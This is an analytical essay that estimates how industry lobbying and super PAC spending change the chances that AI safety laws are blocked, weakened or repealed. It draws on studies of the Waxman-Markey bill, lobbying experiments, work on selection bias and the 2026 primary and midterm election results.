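- Without lobbying: 0.55/0.45 = 1.22
- With lobbying: 0.42/0.58 = 0.72
- Odds ratio: 0.72/1.22 ≈ 0.59

Lobbying multiplied the odds of passage by about 0.59 or, equivalently, the odds of blocking by about 1.7.

The ratio compares all the lobbying with none, so it doesn't measure the effect of an extra $10 million. Dividing 13 points by $700 million wouldn't give that effect either, because both sides' spending had diminishing returns, according to emLab, Meng's research group. The 13 points are also a net effect after supporters' lobbying offset some of the opponents', so the opponents' own effect must have been larger. An analyst who uses the 1.7 ratio should therefore not subtract ordinary counter-spending again.

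The figures also do not mean that lobbying killed the bill, which would still have had a 45% chance of failing without it. If lobbying could only have hurt the bill overall, the probability that it made the difference, given that the bill failed, is 0.13/0.58, or 22%. The Democrats also lost their filibuster-proof Senate majority after Senator Ted Kennedy's death, and President Obama gave priority to health care. McMahon reports in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the researchers could not be certain how much such events mattered. Their data also omit private companies and advocacy groups, though listed companies accounted for about 86% of the spending.

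The weakest part of the result is the difference in effectiveness between losers and winners, which determines whether lobbying helped or hurt the bill. With equal effectiveness and more money on the winners' side, lobbying would probably have left the bill's chances about the same or slightly better. Meng's 2014 paper found no statistically significant difference in returns to lobbying between winners and losers. The 2019 study did find one, but *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports that the researchers could not say why. Losing companies may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues. An abstract of an earlier version on Rode's web page gives the reduction as "up to 12 percentage points", so the total, at least, changed little as the work developed.

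### Why the two results differ

An effect of 13 points is 260 times as large as one of 0.05 points, but much of that gap disappears once the two contests are made comparable.

Most of the energy policies were minor provisions, and those that any coalition lobbied drew about $450,000 of lobbying each. Waxman-Markey drew more lobbying than any other policy between 2000 and 2016, according to Gabbatiss. It also started from a 55% chance, close to the point where a given change in the odds changes the probability most. If lobbying had multiplied the odds of a typical energy policy by the same 0.59, its chance would have fallen by only 3 points, from 8.4% to 5.2%.

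Applying Kang's main formula to Waxman-Markey shows how much of the gap comes from the assumptions. The calculation below starts from 55% and assumes each side spent $350 million, since Gabbatiss describes their spending as comparable. It varies only the number of groups sharing the money.

| Groups on each side | Chance of passage after lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | −2.4 points |
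| 10 | 44.6% | −10.4 points |
| 100 | 26.0% | −29.0 points |

A formula whose average effect is 0.05 points can therefore produce an effect of 10 points for this bill. With one group on each side, the larger sum and better starting chance raise the effect from 0.05 to 2.4 points. Whether it reaches 10 points depends on how many independent groups took part, which is unclear from the data. Hundreds of companies lobbied on the bill, but many had similar interests.

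The studies also measure the stakes differently. Meng and Rode use each company's share price to estimate what it stood to gain or lose, while Kang infers the value of a policy from the decision to lobby on it. Kang's estimate also depends on the unit of analysis. The average effect rose to 0.33 points when Kang merged related policies into 146 larger groups, and it was 0.14 points in an analysis of whole bills.

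Which result applies depends on the AI bill. A minor exemption in a long technology bill resembles the energy policies, so lobbying will probably change its chance of passing by well under one percentage point. A federal AI safety bill that faces heavy industry opposition and has a roughly even chance of passing is closer to Waxman-Markey, so 1.7 is a reasonable high value for the odds ratio on blocking it. But that ratio comes from the most heavily lobbied bill in 17 years, which researchers may have chosen to study because lobbying seemed so important.

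The 1.7 figure should not be used for repeal or preemption, where companies are the challengers, because the companies that fought Waxman-Markey were defenders. For a preemption bill with a 10% chance of passing, $100 million of lobbying multiplies the odds by 1.01 to 1.07 in the main formula and by 1.04 to 1.17 in the alternative, depending on how many groups share the money. These multipliers are close to the four-year ratio of about 1.1 for challengers in the study of 98 issues, although that ratio describes a broad resource advantage rather than a sum of money.

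## Correcting for the ways these studies can mislead

Companies usually know something about how a political fight is going before they decide whether to spend on it. Well-funded fights therefore differ from other fights in ways that affect who wins, and a researcher who compares the two can mistake those differences for the effect of money. This error, called selection bias, can hide a real effect or create a false one, so an analyst should allow for it before applying an odds ratio from lobbying research to an AI safety law.

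### How selection hides an effect or creates one

Suppose an industry wants to block 200 bills, and heavy spending raises the chance of blocking each one by 20 percentage points. Half the bills have little support, and 70% of them would fail without heavy spending. The other half have more support, and 50% of them would fail without it. The industry spends heavily on the bills with more support, where it would otherwise lose more often.

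| Bills | Would fail without heavy spending | Heavy spending? | Actually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with little support | 70 | No | 70 |
| 100 with more support | 50 | Yes | 70 |

A researcher who sees only the last two columns will find that 70% of bills failed whether or not the industry spent heavily, and so will find no correlation between spending and success. Yet by spending heavily, the industry blocked 20 bills that would otherwise have passed. Its spending raised the odds of blocking the stronger bills from 1 (a 50% chance) to 2.33 (a 70% chance).

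Suppose the industry wants to repeal 200 existing laws and its spending has no effect. Half the laws have firm support and a 10% chance of repeal. The other half have lost many of their supporters and have a 30% chance. If companies spend heavily only on the second group, because repeal looks achievable there, 30% of the laws that attract heavy spending will be repealed, compared with 10% of the others. The odds ratio between the two groups is 3.9, although the true ratio for the effect of spending is 1.

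In both cases

r_obs = r × s

- r_obs is the odds ratio a researcher observes between fights with heavy and light spending.
- r is the true effect of heavy spending on the odds.
- s is the odds ratio that would separate the two groups of fights if nobody spent heavily on either.

In the blocking example, s is 0.43, which exactly offsets the true ratio of 2.33. In the repeal example, s is 3.9 and accounts for the whole result. Nobody can observe s directly, but research on how lobbyists choose which issues to fight over helps show whether it is above or below 1.

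### Where lobbyists choose to spend

de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, review several regularities. Groups lobby more when an issue is prominent or the stakes are high, and lobbying spending in US states rises by 19% during budget periods. For a company defending the status quo, a bill with a real chance of passing is more threatening than one that will die anyway. That would put s below 1 and hide some of the effect of money on blocking.

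Lobbyists also concentrate on allies and undecided legislators, and tend to leave committed opponents alone. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by arguing that a group gives information and labor to legislators who share its goals to help them pursue those goals. Heavily lobbied legislators would then vote the group's way even if the lobbying changed nobody's mind.

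Campaign money raises the same problem. Chris Micheli, a veteran California lobbyist, told CalMatters (2024) that most Democratic legislators would be sympathetic to unions even without union contributions. *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, which draws on more than 75 million federal records, found that groups donate to legislators they expect to work on issues the groups will later lobby on. These patterns push s above 1 and make money look more effective than it is.

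In Hawaii's 2025 session, 27 organizations lobbied on a bill to create a working group on compensation for wildfire victims, more than on any other bill. It died in a Senate committee without a hearing, according to Civil Beat's *The Sunshine Blog* (2025). A paid family leave bill drew the second-most organizations, 22, and died the same way in the House. Lobbyists may have killed these bills, or the bills may have attracted lobbyists because they were contentious. The counts also do not separate supporters from opponents.

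For AI laws, the likely direction of the bias depends on whether companies are trying to block a rule or repeal one. Studies of blocking probably understate the effect of money, because opponents have little reason to spend against a bill that is already failing. Kang's energy data are a partial exception, since companies often opposed policies with almost no chance of passing. Studies of repeal probably overstate the effect, since few companies would have reason to finance a hopeless attempt.

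### What the outcome data leave out

Studies of introduced bills also miss the effect of lobbying that stops bills from being introduced. Suppose legislators have ideas for 100 AI bills, of which 20 would become law if nobody lobbied. Companies persuade them to drop 30, including 9 of the 20. Lobbying doesn't affect the other 70, which are introduced, and 11 pass. A study of those 70 bills would find no effect, although lobbying had cut the number of new laws from 20 to 11. Bombardini and Trebbi list lobbying's influence on which policies advance among the field's main unsolved methodological problems.

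Studies of repeal have the same gap. Companies can draft a repeal bill and find a legislator to introduce it, and a study that starts with introduced bills would miss that contribution. In both cases, the error leads to an underestimate of how effective the spending is.

Spending by opposing sides can also cancel out. If opponents' money multiplies the odds of blocking a bill by 1.5 and supporters' money divides them by 1.5, bills with heavy spending on both sides will fail as often as bills with none. A study of total spending would then find no effect, even though opponents' spending alone would multiply the odds by 1.5. Separating the two sides requires knowing each group's position, which federal reports omit. Kim (2025) used language models to help identify these positions for bills in seven Congresses.

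Coding each bill as passed or failed understates the industry's influence in some cases and overstates it in others. New York's weakened RAISE Act would count as a defeat for the industry, and Colorado's partial replacement of its AI law would count as a complete repeal. Companies sometimes drop their opposition after securing amendments, so their lobbying can even appear to have helped a bill pass. Tracking individual provisions, as Kang does, would catch duties that legislators delete, but researchers have to compare the wording to catch duties that legislators weaken.

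### Experiments and state records

*How Lobbying Matters*, the 2025 review by Garlick, Junk and Brown, argues that researchers have largely overcome these problems. Political scientists failed for decades to find the influence that the public suspected, but the review argues that they have found it within the last decade by using causal methods and better data and by studying more parts of government. It concludes that lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, change officials' positions with information, and gain from mobilizing citizens or coalitions. However, each of these effects could be small, and estimating Δ requires knowing their size.

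Random assignment removes selection bias because chance decides whom a lobbyist contacts. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments with three working lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

In the first, a veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen members of a Southern legislature in person on some of 16 veterans' bills. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. The rate was 26.7% when a legislative staffer gave the same information, but the staffer's advantage shrank to about 4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent members of a Northern legislature information about higher-education programs. The researchers counted tweets of support and again found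 no gain.

These results are weaker evidence that lobbying is ineffective than they first appear. In the second and third experiments, the control group also received the lobbyist's request to tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the research sheet. The two groups together produced 21 tweets of support. A simple calculation that treats each observation as independent gives an odds ratio of 0.6, with a 95% range of about 0.25 to 1.5. The experiments therefore cannot rule out many of the odds ratios that matter for AI laws. They also tested support for modest bills, whereas an industry campaign against a safety law would use many lobbyists and might threaten a legislator's seat.

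Camp and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group made state legislators no more likely to support its bill.

All of these experiments measure legislators' public positions. The most useful data on what happens to bills come from states that require fuller disclosure than Congress does. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin make organizations report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses those records and finds that lobbying predicts what happens to bills, especially when groups lobby against them. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills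 reached the agenda, but it did not appear to win votes on the committees that handled them.

This fits the idea that opponents succeed by keeping bills from coming up at all. In a repeal fight, the law's supporters have that advantage, because they are the ones trying to stop a bill. But Butler and Miller show only that lobbying predicts outcomes, not that it causes them, since groups may oppose bills that legislative leaders already dislike.

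In California, outside groups can also influence the agenda by writing a bill and finding a legislator to introduce it. Official analyses name the group as a sponsor. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40% of bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of bills that became law. Sponsored bills therefore passed at more than 2.25 times the rate of other bills (0.6/0.4 divided by 0.4/0.6).

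The link remained when Kroeger compared bills with similar recorded characteristics. This comparison reduces selection bias but does not remove it, because groups may choose proposals and legislators with good prospects for reasons that no dataset records. The 2.25 figure also covers all kinds of sponsors and bills on every subject. It shows that an industry could plausibly help itself by drafting a repeal bill, but it does not estimate how much.

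### Small effects on votes in Congress

Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, found much smaller effects on how members of Congress vote. Lobbying reports do not name the legislators whom lobbyists contact, so Serlin and You inferred contact from campaign donations. They counted a group as connected to a legislator if the group hired a lobbyist on an issue and that lobbyist donated to the legislator.

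Their model of a vote is

P(yes) = α + θF + δ(ln n₁ − ln n₂)

- α is the bill's general level of support.
- θ is the legislator's ideology, and F measures which way the bill divides legislators and how sharply.
- n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of groups lobbying that legislator for and against the bill.
- δ is the effect of lobbying.

The estimate of δ was 0.018 for health care, 0.009 for the environment and 0.007 for immigration, though the immigration estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On health care, a 10% increase in the number of groups lobbying a legislator for a bill raised the probability of a yes vote by about 0.2 percentage points. By the same formula, doubling the number of groups would add 1.3 points, and a tenfold increase would add 4.2.

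Small changes in individual votes can still decide a close contest. The health care estimate implies that a bill's supporters would gain five or six votes if they doubled their groups' connections to all 435 House members. That could pass a preemption bill in an evenly divided House, but it would not have changed the outcome of the Senate's 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium in 2025.

Lobbying also tended to follow district opinion. When one district was a standard deviation more conservative than another on an issue, the groups lobbying its representative were about a quarter of a standard deviation more conservative. Serlin and You estimate that removing lobbying would slightly weaken the link between voters' views and legislators' votes. If AI companies behave the same way, they will find fewer legislators worth lobbying in districts where voters want safety rules.

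The model accounts for a legislator's general ideology, but lobbyists may also know that a legislator likes a particular bill, which would make δ too high. Errors in the donation-based measure of contact would probably make δ too low. Opposing groups' efforts may offset each other in the final count even though they lobbied the same legislator on only 2% of votes, because each side can lobby its own allies. Both sides lobbied on 31% of Kang's energy policies.

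Serlin and You's results are compatible with those from the state legislatures, because lobbying may change few votes and still affect which bills get a vote. The congressional results suggest that companies seeking a repeal will struggle to win over legislators who voted for the law, but the state results suggest that they might do better by persuading a committee chair to take up a repeal bill.

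Serlin and You's data include attempts to repeal an enacted law, the Affordable Care Act. Lobbying against repeal was one of the main reasons that lobbying as a whole shifted health care votes to the left. Because those lobbyists were defending the law, this is better evidence about counter-spending than about the industry's money. Neither the experiments nor the voting data measure whether heavier opposition makes enacted laws more likely to be reversed over several years.

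### Lobbying after a law passes

Most models of lobbying end with the vote, but companies often keep lobbying on a law after it passes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 with 174 House bills that became law. Among reports with clear dates, 44% described lobbying after Congress's final vote. Counting every doubtful case as lobbying before the vote lowers the share to 37%. Average spending per issue was about the same before and after the vote, at roughly $50,000 a report.

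Much of the later lobbying concerned details that Congress had left to regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of US financial regulation, left agencies to work out at least 243 rules. CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, two companies in derivatives trading, both strongly opposed the act, but after it passed they fought each other over a rule limiting the size of traders' positions.

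Hye Young You argues that vague laws draw more lobbying after they pass because companies have more left to win. Officials have little room to reinterpret a 72-hour reporting deadline in an AI safety law, but they may have more room with the definition of a reportable incident, since they have to decide borderline cases. Companies can also press for a small enforcement budget, which would weaken even a precisely worded duty.

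An analyst who stops counting induced spending when the governor signs the bill will miss a large part of it. If state lobbying follows the federal pattern, every dollar spent on lobbying before the final vote is followed by about 77 cents afterwards (0.436/0.564). This ratio applies only to lobbying, and it measures how much is spent, not whether the spending works. It also comes from You's sample, which contains only federal bills that became law.

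Opposition spending after enactment mostly threatens to weaken a rule, since a company that has lost the main vote can usually gain more from a favorable definition than from a long campaign for repeal. But it can also win a delay that leaves time for reversal, as in Colorado. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* attributed that delay to industry pressure.

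### Whether public attention protects a law

Rulemaking usually attracts less public attention than a vote, which may give lobbyists more influence over it. According to a review from the Independent Institute, political scientist Amy McKay's book *Stealth Lobbying* finds that lobbyists have more influence when the public pays less attention. One likely reason is that legislators risk more by siding with an industry when voters are watching. Attention can also bring in organized opponents, against whom business did worse in the 98-issue study.

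Other evidence suggests that public attention gives rules only limited protection from lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter's review found that prominent issues attract more lobbying, so attention may increase lobbying spending as well as resistance to it. The Waxman-Markey climate bill was highly prominent, yet Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying reduced its chances of passing. Serlin and You found the largest effect in health care, an issue that voters follow closely. And in Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, policies that newspapers covered heavily before the vote were somewhat less likely to last.

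Industry spending may have less effect on a well-publicized vote in Congress or a state legislature because the public is paying attention, but the evidence is too mixed to justify lowering the estimate by much. Public attention is no reason to lower the estimate for technical rules that few people read.

### Adjusting an effect size

The rule below accounts for these considerations by widening the range around a study's odds ratio. Each factor applies to one end of the range. A factor of 1.2 means multiplying the top by 1.2 or dividing the bottom by 1.2. The factors are judgments based on the evidence above.

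| Source of error | Blocking a proposal | Reversing an enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Extend the top by 1.5 and the bottom by 1.2 | Extend the bottom by 1.5 and the top by 1.2 |
| Bills that nobody introduces | Extend the top by 1.2 | Extend the top by 1.2 |
| Opposing sums that cancel | Keep a net effect if supporters will respond as usual; otherwise use the effect of one side's money | Same |
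| Pass-or-fail coding | Estimate dilution separately | Count only changes that meet the definition of reversal |
| Public attention | Extend the bottom by 1.2 for a prominent vote | Same |

The selection factor of 1.5 would be right if the laws that companies spent heavily on had a 14% chance of reversal for reasons unrelated to money, and the laws they spent lightly on had a 10% chance. An analyst with evidence about s for a particular set of fights should divide the observed ratio by that value instead of 1.5. A randomized experiment needs no correction for selection, though its result may not transfer to a large industry campaign. The factor for missing bills is unnecessary when the question is about a bill already introduced.

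If the errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be at their worst together, so multiplying every factor would make the range too wide. The analyst can instead take the natural logarithm of each factor, square the logarithms, add them, take the square root and convert back:

K = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …))

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the factors for one end of the range, including one for the study's statistical uncertainty, and K is the combined factor.

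The 98-issue study gives a four-year ratio for challengers of 1.1, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.8. Applying this ratio to a prominent preemption bill that nobody has yet introduced means widening both ends of the interval. The top is 1.64 times the central value, and combining 1.64 with the factors of 1.2 for selection and 1.2 for missing bills gives a K of 1.74 and a new top of 1.9. The central value is 1.57 times the bottom, and combining 1.57 with the factors of 1.5 for selection and 1.2 for public attention gives a K of 1.89 and a new bottom of 0.6. The range grows only slightly, to 0.6–1.9, because the study's small sample already makes it wide.

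These ratios describe a full move from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage. The analyst should correct them before scaling them down for a smaller sum, because scaling down the effect also shrinks any error in it. If the induced spending covers a quarter of the distance, the range becomes 0.87 to 1.18. From a base probability of 10%, the chance of preemption would then be between 8.8%, which would mean the spending backfires, and 11.6%, with a central estimate of 10.2%.

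## Converting election spending into policy outcomes

Super PAC money can threaten an AI safety law only by changing who wins a seat, helping donors get meetings with officials, or making legislators afraid of becoming the next target. Lobbying research doesn't directly measure any of these effects, so the effect of election spending needs a separate estimate.

### From a campaign advertisement to a vote

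For a single race, the effect of the spending on a bill's chance of becoming law is a product:

Δ = Δw × Δv × d

- Δw is the change in the preferred candidate's chance of winning.
- Δv is how much likelier that candidate is than the opponent to vote for the bill.
- d is the chance that one legislator's vote decides whether the bill becomes law.

The examples below use a bill in Congress that would preempt state AI laws. When the effects are small, an analyst can add them up across races.

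### How much spending changes a candidate's chances

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, then ran nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 percentage points among the people reached (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). At best, the campaigns persuaded about one voter in 175. The average effect in the nine new experiments was zero.

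Kalla and Broockman suggest that campaign contact in the autumn has little effect because most voters follow the party label and have already heard the main arguments by then. Contact earlier in the year seemed to persuade voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had disappeared by election day in the studies that checked again.

In primaries, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 4.5 points, but this rests on only seven estimates, and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The estimates range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for home visits by the candidate. None tested television or online advertising, which super PACs rely on. Only two of the general-election estimates covered television, at −0.4 and 1.2 points. A heavy advertising campaign might therefore do somewhat better than the 0.13-point average, especially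 in congressional races, where voters know less about the candidates than in presidential races.

The voters contacted in these experiments were chosen at random, so opponents could not target the same people in response. The results therefore measure the effect of one side's spending without counter-spending, and the analyst has to add the effect of counter-spending separately.

A change in vote share then has to become a change in the chance of winning:

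Δw = Φ((μ + m − 50)/σ) − Φ((μ − 50)/σ)

Here μ is the candidate's expected share of the two-party vote, m is the number of points the spending adds, σ is the typical error in the forecast, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes a σ of 4 points.

| Expected vote share | Gain in chance of winning if m = 0.13 | If m = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 points | 5.5 points |
| 53% | 1.0 point | 3.9 points |
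| 60% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |

Spending hardly changes who wins a safe seat. It can have more effect in an even primary between two candidates. If the forecast error there is 8 points, a gain of 4.5 points in vote share raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 71%.

### How much the winner changes the vote

*Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall, 2015) compares districts that a Republican barely won with districts that a Republican barely lost, using the same close-vote method as Freitas-Groff's referendum study. In the US House, a Republican who barely won was 39 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote than a Democrat who barely won. The gap was 43 points in the US Senate and 38 to 41 points in state legislatures.

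The difference also lasts. A district that narrowly elects one party is more likely than not to have a representative of that party ten years later, and Fowler and Hall found no sign that legislators moved toward their districts' views over time. A seat that changed parties in 2026 could therefore still affect a preemption vote in 2030.

However, the 40-point gap is an average over all recorded votes, and party predicts votes on AI much less well. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, all but one Republican joined every Democrat when the Senate voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Because the Senate had 53 Republicans, the gap between the parties on that vote was about 2 points. Some senators may have joined the majority only because the result was already clear, so 2 points is probably too low for a close vote.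 But Republicans remain openly split on AI, and both AI networks support candidates from both parties.

Spending is more likely to decide a primary than a general election, but the candidate who would otherwise have won the primary usually belongs to the same party and may hold similar views on AI. A general election offers a clearer choice between parties, but advertising persuades few voters. Spending poses the greatest risk in an open primary for a safe seat where the candidates disagree about AI, because the winner could hold the seat for many years.

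### The chance that one vote decides

Suppose a preemption bill is as likely to pass the House as to fail, and forecasts of the count are typically wrong by 20 votes. The chance that one vote decides the result is then about 0.4/20, or 2%. If the bill is expected to fall 40 votes short, the chance drops to about 0.3%. The bill also has to reach the floor, pass the Senate and get the president's signature. If the chance of all three is one in four, d falls to 0.5% for the evenly balanced bill and to less than 0.1% for the bill expected to fall short.

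The table applies the formula to ten competitive House races. The values are assumptions guided by the evidence above.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chance of winning, Δw | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
| Difference in the seat's vote, Δv | 2 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| Chance that one vote decides, d | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Effect of one race | 0.00002 points | 0.0025 points | 0.08 points |
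| Effect of ten races | 0.0002 points | 0.025 points | 0.8 points |

In the central case, the effects of spending on who wins the ten races combined add an average of 0.05 votes for the bill (10 × 0.05 × 0.10). The high case adds less than half a vote and requires all three inputs to be high at once.

One seat can also decide which party controls a chamber and therefore which bills come up for a vote. That did not happen in the House in 2026, when Democrats flipped more than 40 seats, according to Gage. A single seat matters more in a smaller legislature. New York's Senate has 63 members, and if forecasts of an evenly split vote there were typically off by five votes, one vote would have about an 8% chance of deciding it. A super PAC's spending could therefore have more effect per seat in state races than in congressional races.

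Fowler and Hall point out that recorded votes don't capture work in committees and private bargaining. A member who writes bills and recruits colleagues can influence policy by more than their own vote, and the formula leaves that out.

### Whether money improves access

Legislators may be more willing to meet campaign donors. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. It described them as "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of the requests and as "local constituents" in the rest.

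When offices knew they were dealing with donors, 12.5% (8 of 64) arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) of the other offices. With so few meetings, the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind, but they met with more senior people.

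The emails did not say that the donors had given to that particular legislator. Offices may have hoped for future gifts or wanted to keep the money from an opponent. They could have either motive with super PAC donors too.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no advantage for donors who requested public records from local governments in five states (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). That result is weak evidence about whether donors get more meetings with members of Congress, because officials generally have a legal duty to answer records requests but not to grant meetings.

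The access experiment's odds ratio of about 6 applies to getting a senior meeting, and the experiment does not measure influence over laws. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the chemical bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. The odds ratio would therefore be badly wrong as an estimate of r, the factor by which money multiplies the odds of reversal.

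Access matters mainly because it makes lobbying more effective. If it doubled the effect of a lobbying campaign that had an odds ratio of 1.05, the ratio would become about 1.10 (1.05²). But companies that lobby heavily often make campaign contributions too, so estimates from lobbying studies may already include some of the benefit of access. An analyst should add an access effect only if the super PAC money provides access that the companies' other spending did not.

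### Legislators who back down before anyone spends

A super PAC can influence legislators without spending money on their races. The crypto network Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter. Both lost, and according to The Argument, their defeats probably made other candidates hesitant to propose crypto regulation. Fairshake's advertisements avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024), but politicians knew why it was attacking its targets even if voters did not.

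*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how such threats work. Suppose that supporting an industry costs a candidate one point of vote share, and that the industry's money is worth two points to a candidate who supports it when the opponent does not. Each candidate then does better by supporting the industry, which brings a net gain of one point if the opponent refuses and avoids falling behind if the opponent agrees. Both candidates therefore agree, and the industry doesn't need to pay either one. An earlier version, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), predicts this outcome in races that are close enough.

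The result holds only if the industry's money gains a candidate more votes than supporting the industry loses. If supporting AI companies lost a candidate three points of vote share and their money gained only two, neither candidate would agree to support them.

Fear of attack could have a much larger effect than replacing legislators. Suppose it made every House member half a percentage point more likely to vote for preemption. The bill would gain about two votes on average. With d at 0.5%, its chance of becoming law would rise by 1.1 percentage points, more than 40 times the central estimate for ten House races.

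Deterrence can also block new rules. If a proposed safety law had a 20% chance of passing, and there was a 10% chance that fear would make its sponsor drop it, its chance of passing would fall to 18% and the odds of it being blocked would rise by a factor of 1.14. Both examples are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how often legislators abandon AI bills for this reason.

Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing legislators' activity on AI bills before and after a well-publicized attack. If the attack frightened legislators, those with the most to lose, such as members planning to run for Congress, should introduce and co-sponsor fewer AI bills than retiring members do. Requests to legislative drafting offices would be especially useful, since they could reveal bills that sponsors prepared and then abandoned. Confidential interviews could help explain why. A fall in the number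 of AI bills would not be enough to show deterrence, because sponsors might also be waiting for Congress to act.

The available cases are mixed. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He publicly defied the White House for months and still won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios. Illinois enacted its audit law four months after AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the state's Democratic primaries, where they mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). These cases show that threats do not always work, but legislators who quietly backed down would rarely make the news.

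### What happened to Alex Bores

By Sledge's count, the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, 42% of their 2026 primary spending. Micah Lasher beat him with 39% of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppose Leading the Future's spending reduced Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and Lasher is 2 percentage points more likely than Bores to vote for preemption. With d at 0.5%, the spending would have raised the chance of preemption by 0.002 percentage points. Its effect on policy therefore depends almost entirely on what other legislators learned from it.

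Legislators could have drawn opposite lessons from Bores's loss. One might notice that the author of a safety law came under heavy attack and lost, and another that supporters of regulation outspent the attackers to defend him. A critic of Leading the Future told Axios that a backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Asked about the loss, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

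The safety side did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Public First had hoped to claim credit for electing "a vocal AI regulation champion". We cannot tell from the result how much each side's money affected the vote, and Bores might have done better or worse if neither side had spent anything.

### The November results

By 4 November, White had counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which crypto and AI groups had spent money. The groups' side lost nine of them. Across the twelve races, the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

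One race dominates these totals. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Without that race, more of the money went to winners than to losers. The totals are therefore weak evidence about AI spending.

Leading the Future won mainly in safe seats. By Gage's account, it lost all three competitive general election races it entered, including South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham.

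Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than money. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while its Republicans lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. The same network funded both, but Democrats had a very good year. The populist groups claimed that all 11 of their targets lost, but they counted Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and nine of the ten people on their list were Republicans.

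The industry and its critics interpret the year's election results differently. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and points to 2028. Fairshake pointed to its overall win rate. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers.

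Supporting safe candidates can still serve a purpose. White describes it as a way to reward loyalty. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mainly to candidates who will win easily. These donations may improve the groups' access later.

The resulting win rates are weak evidence that the spending had any effect. Suppose a group whose money has no effect supports 80 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance. On average, 86 of the 100 would win without its money. In 2024, 27 of the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, already had at least a 90% chance of winning, according to White.

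Competitive races are a better test, but there are few of them. Fairshake won ten of 18 such races, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 31% to 78%. A loss does not prove that the money had no effect, since a candidate could gain two points from it and still lose by one. A better measure would compare each candidate's vote share with a forecast made before the spending, after allowing for the national swing toward Democrats.

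### When visible spending backfires

Heavy spending can draw attention to an issue that the spender would prefer voters to ignore. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Kalla and Broockman's persuasion research suggests why such attacks might work. It found no effect with rare exceptions, one of which came when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side worked hard to tell persuadable voters about it.

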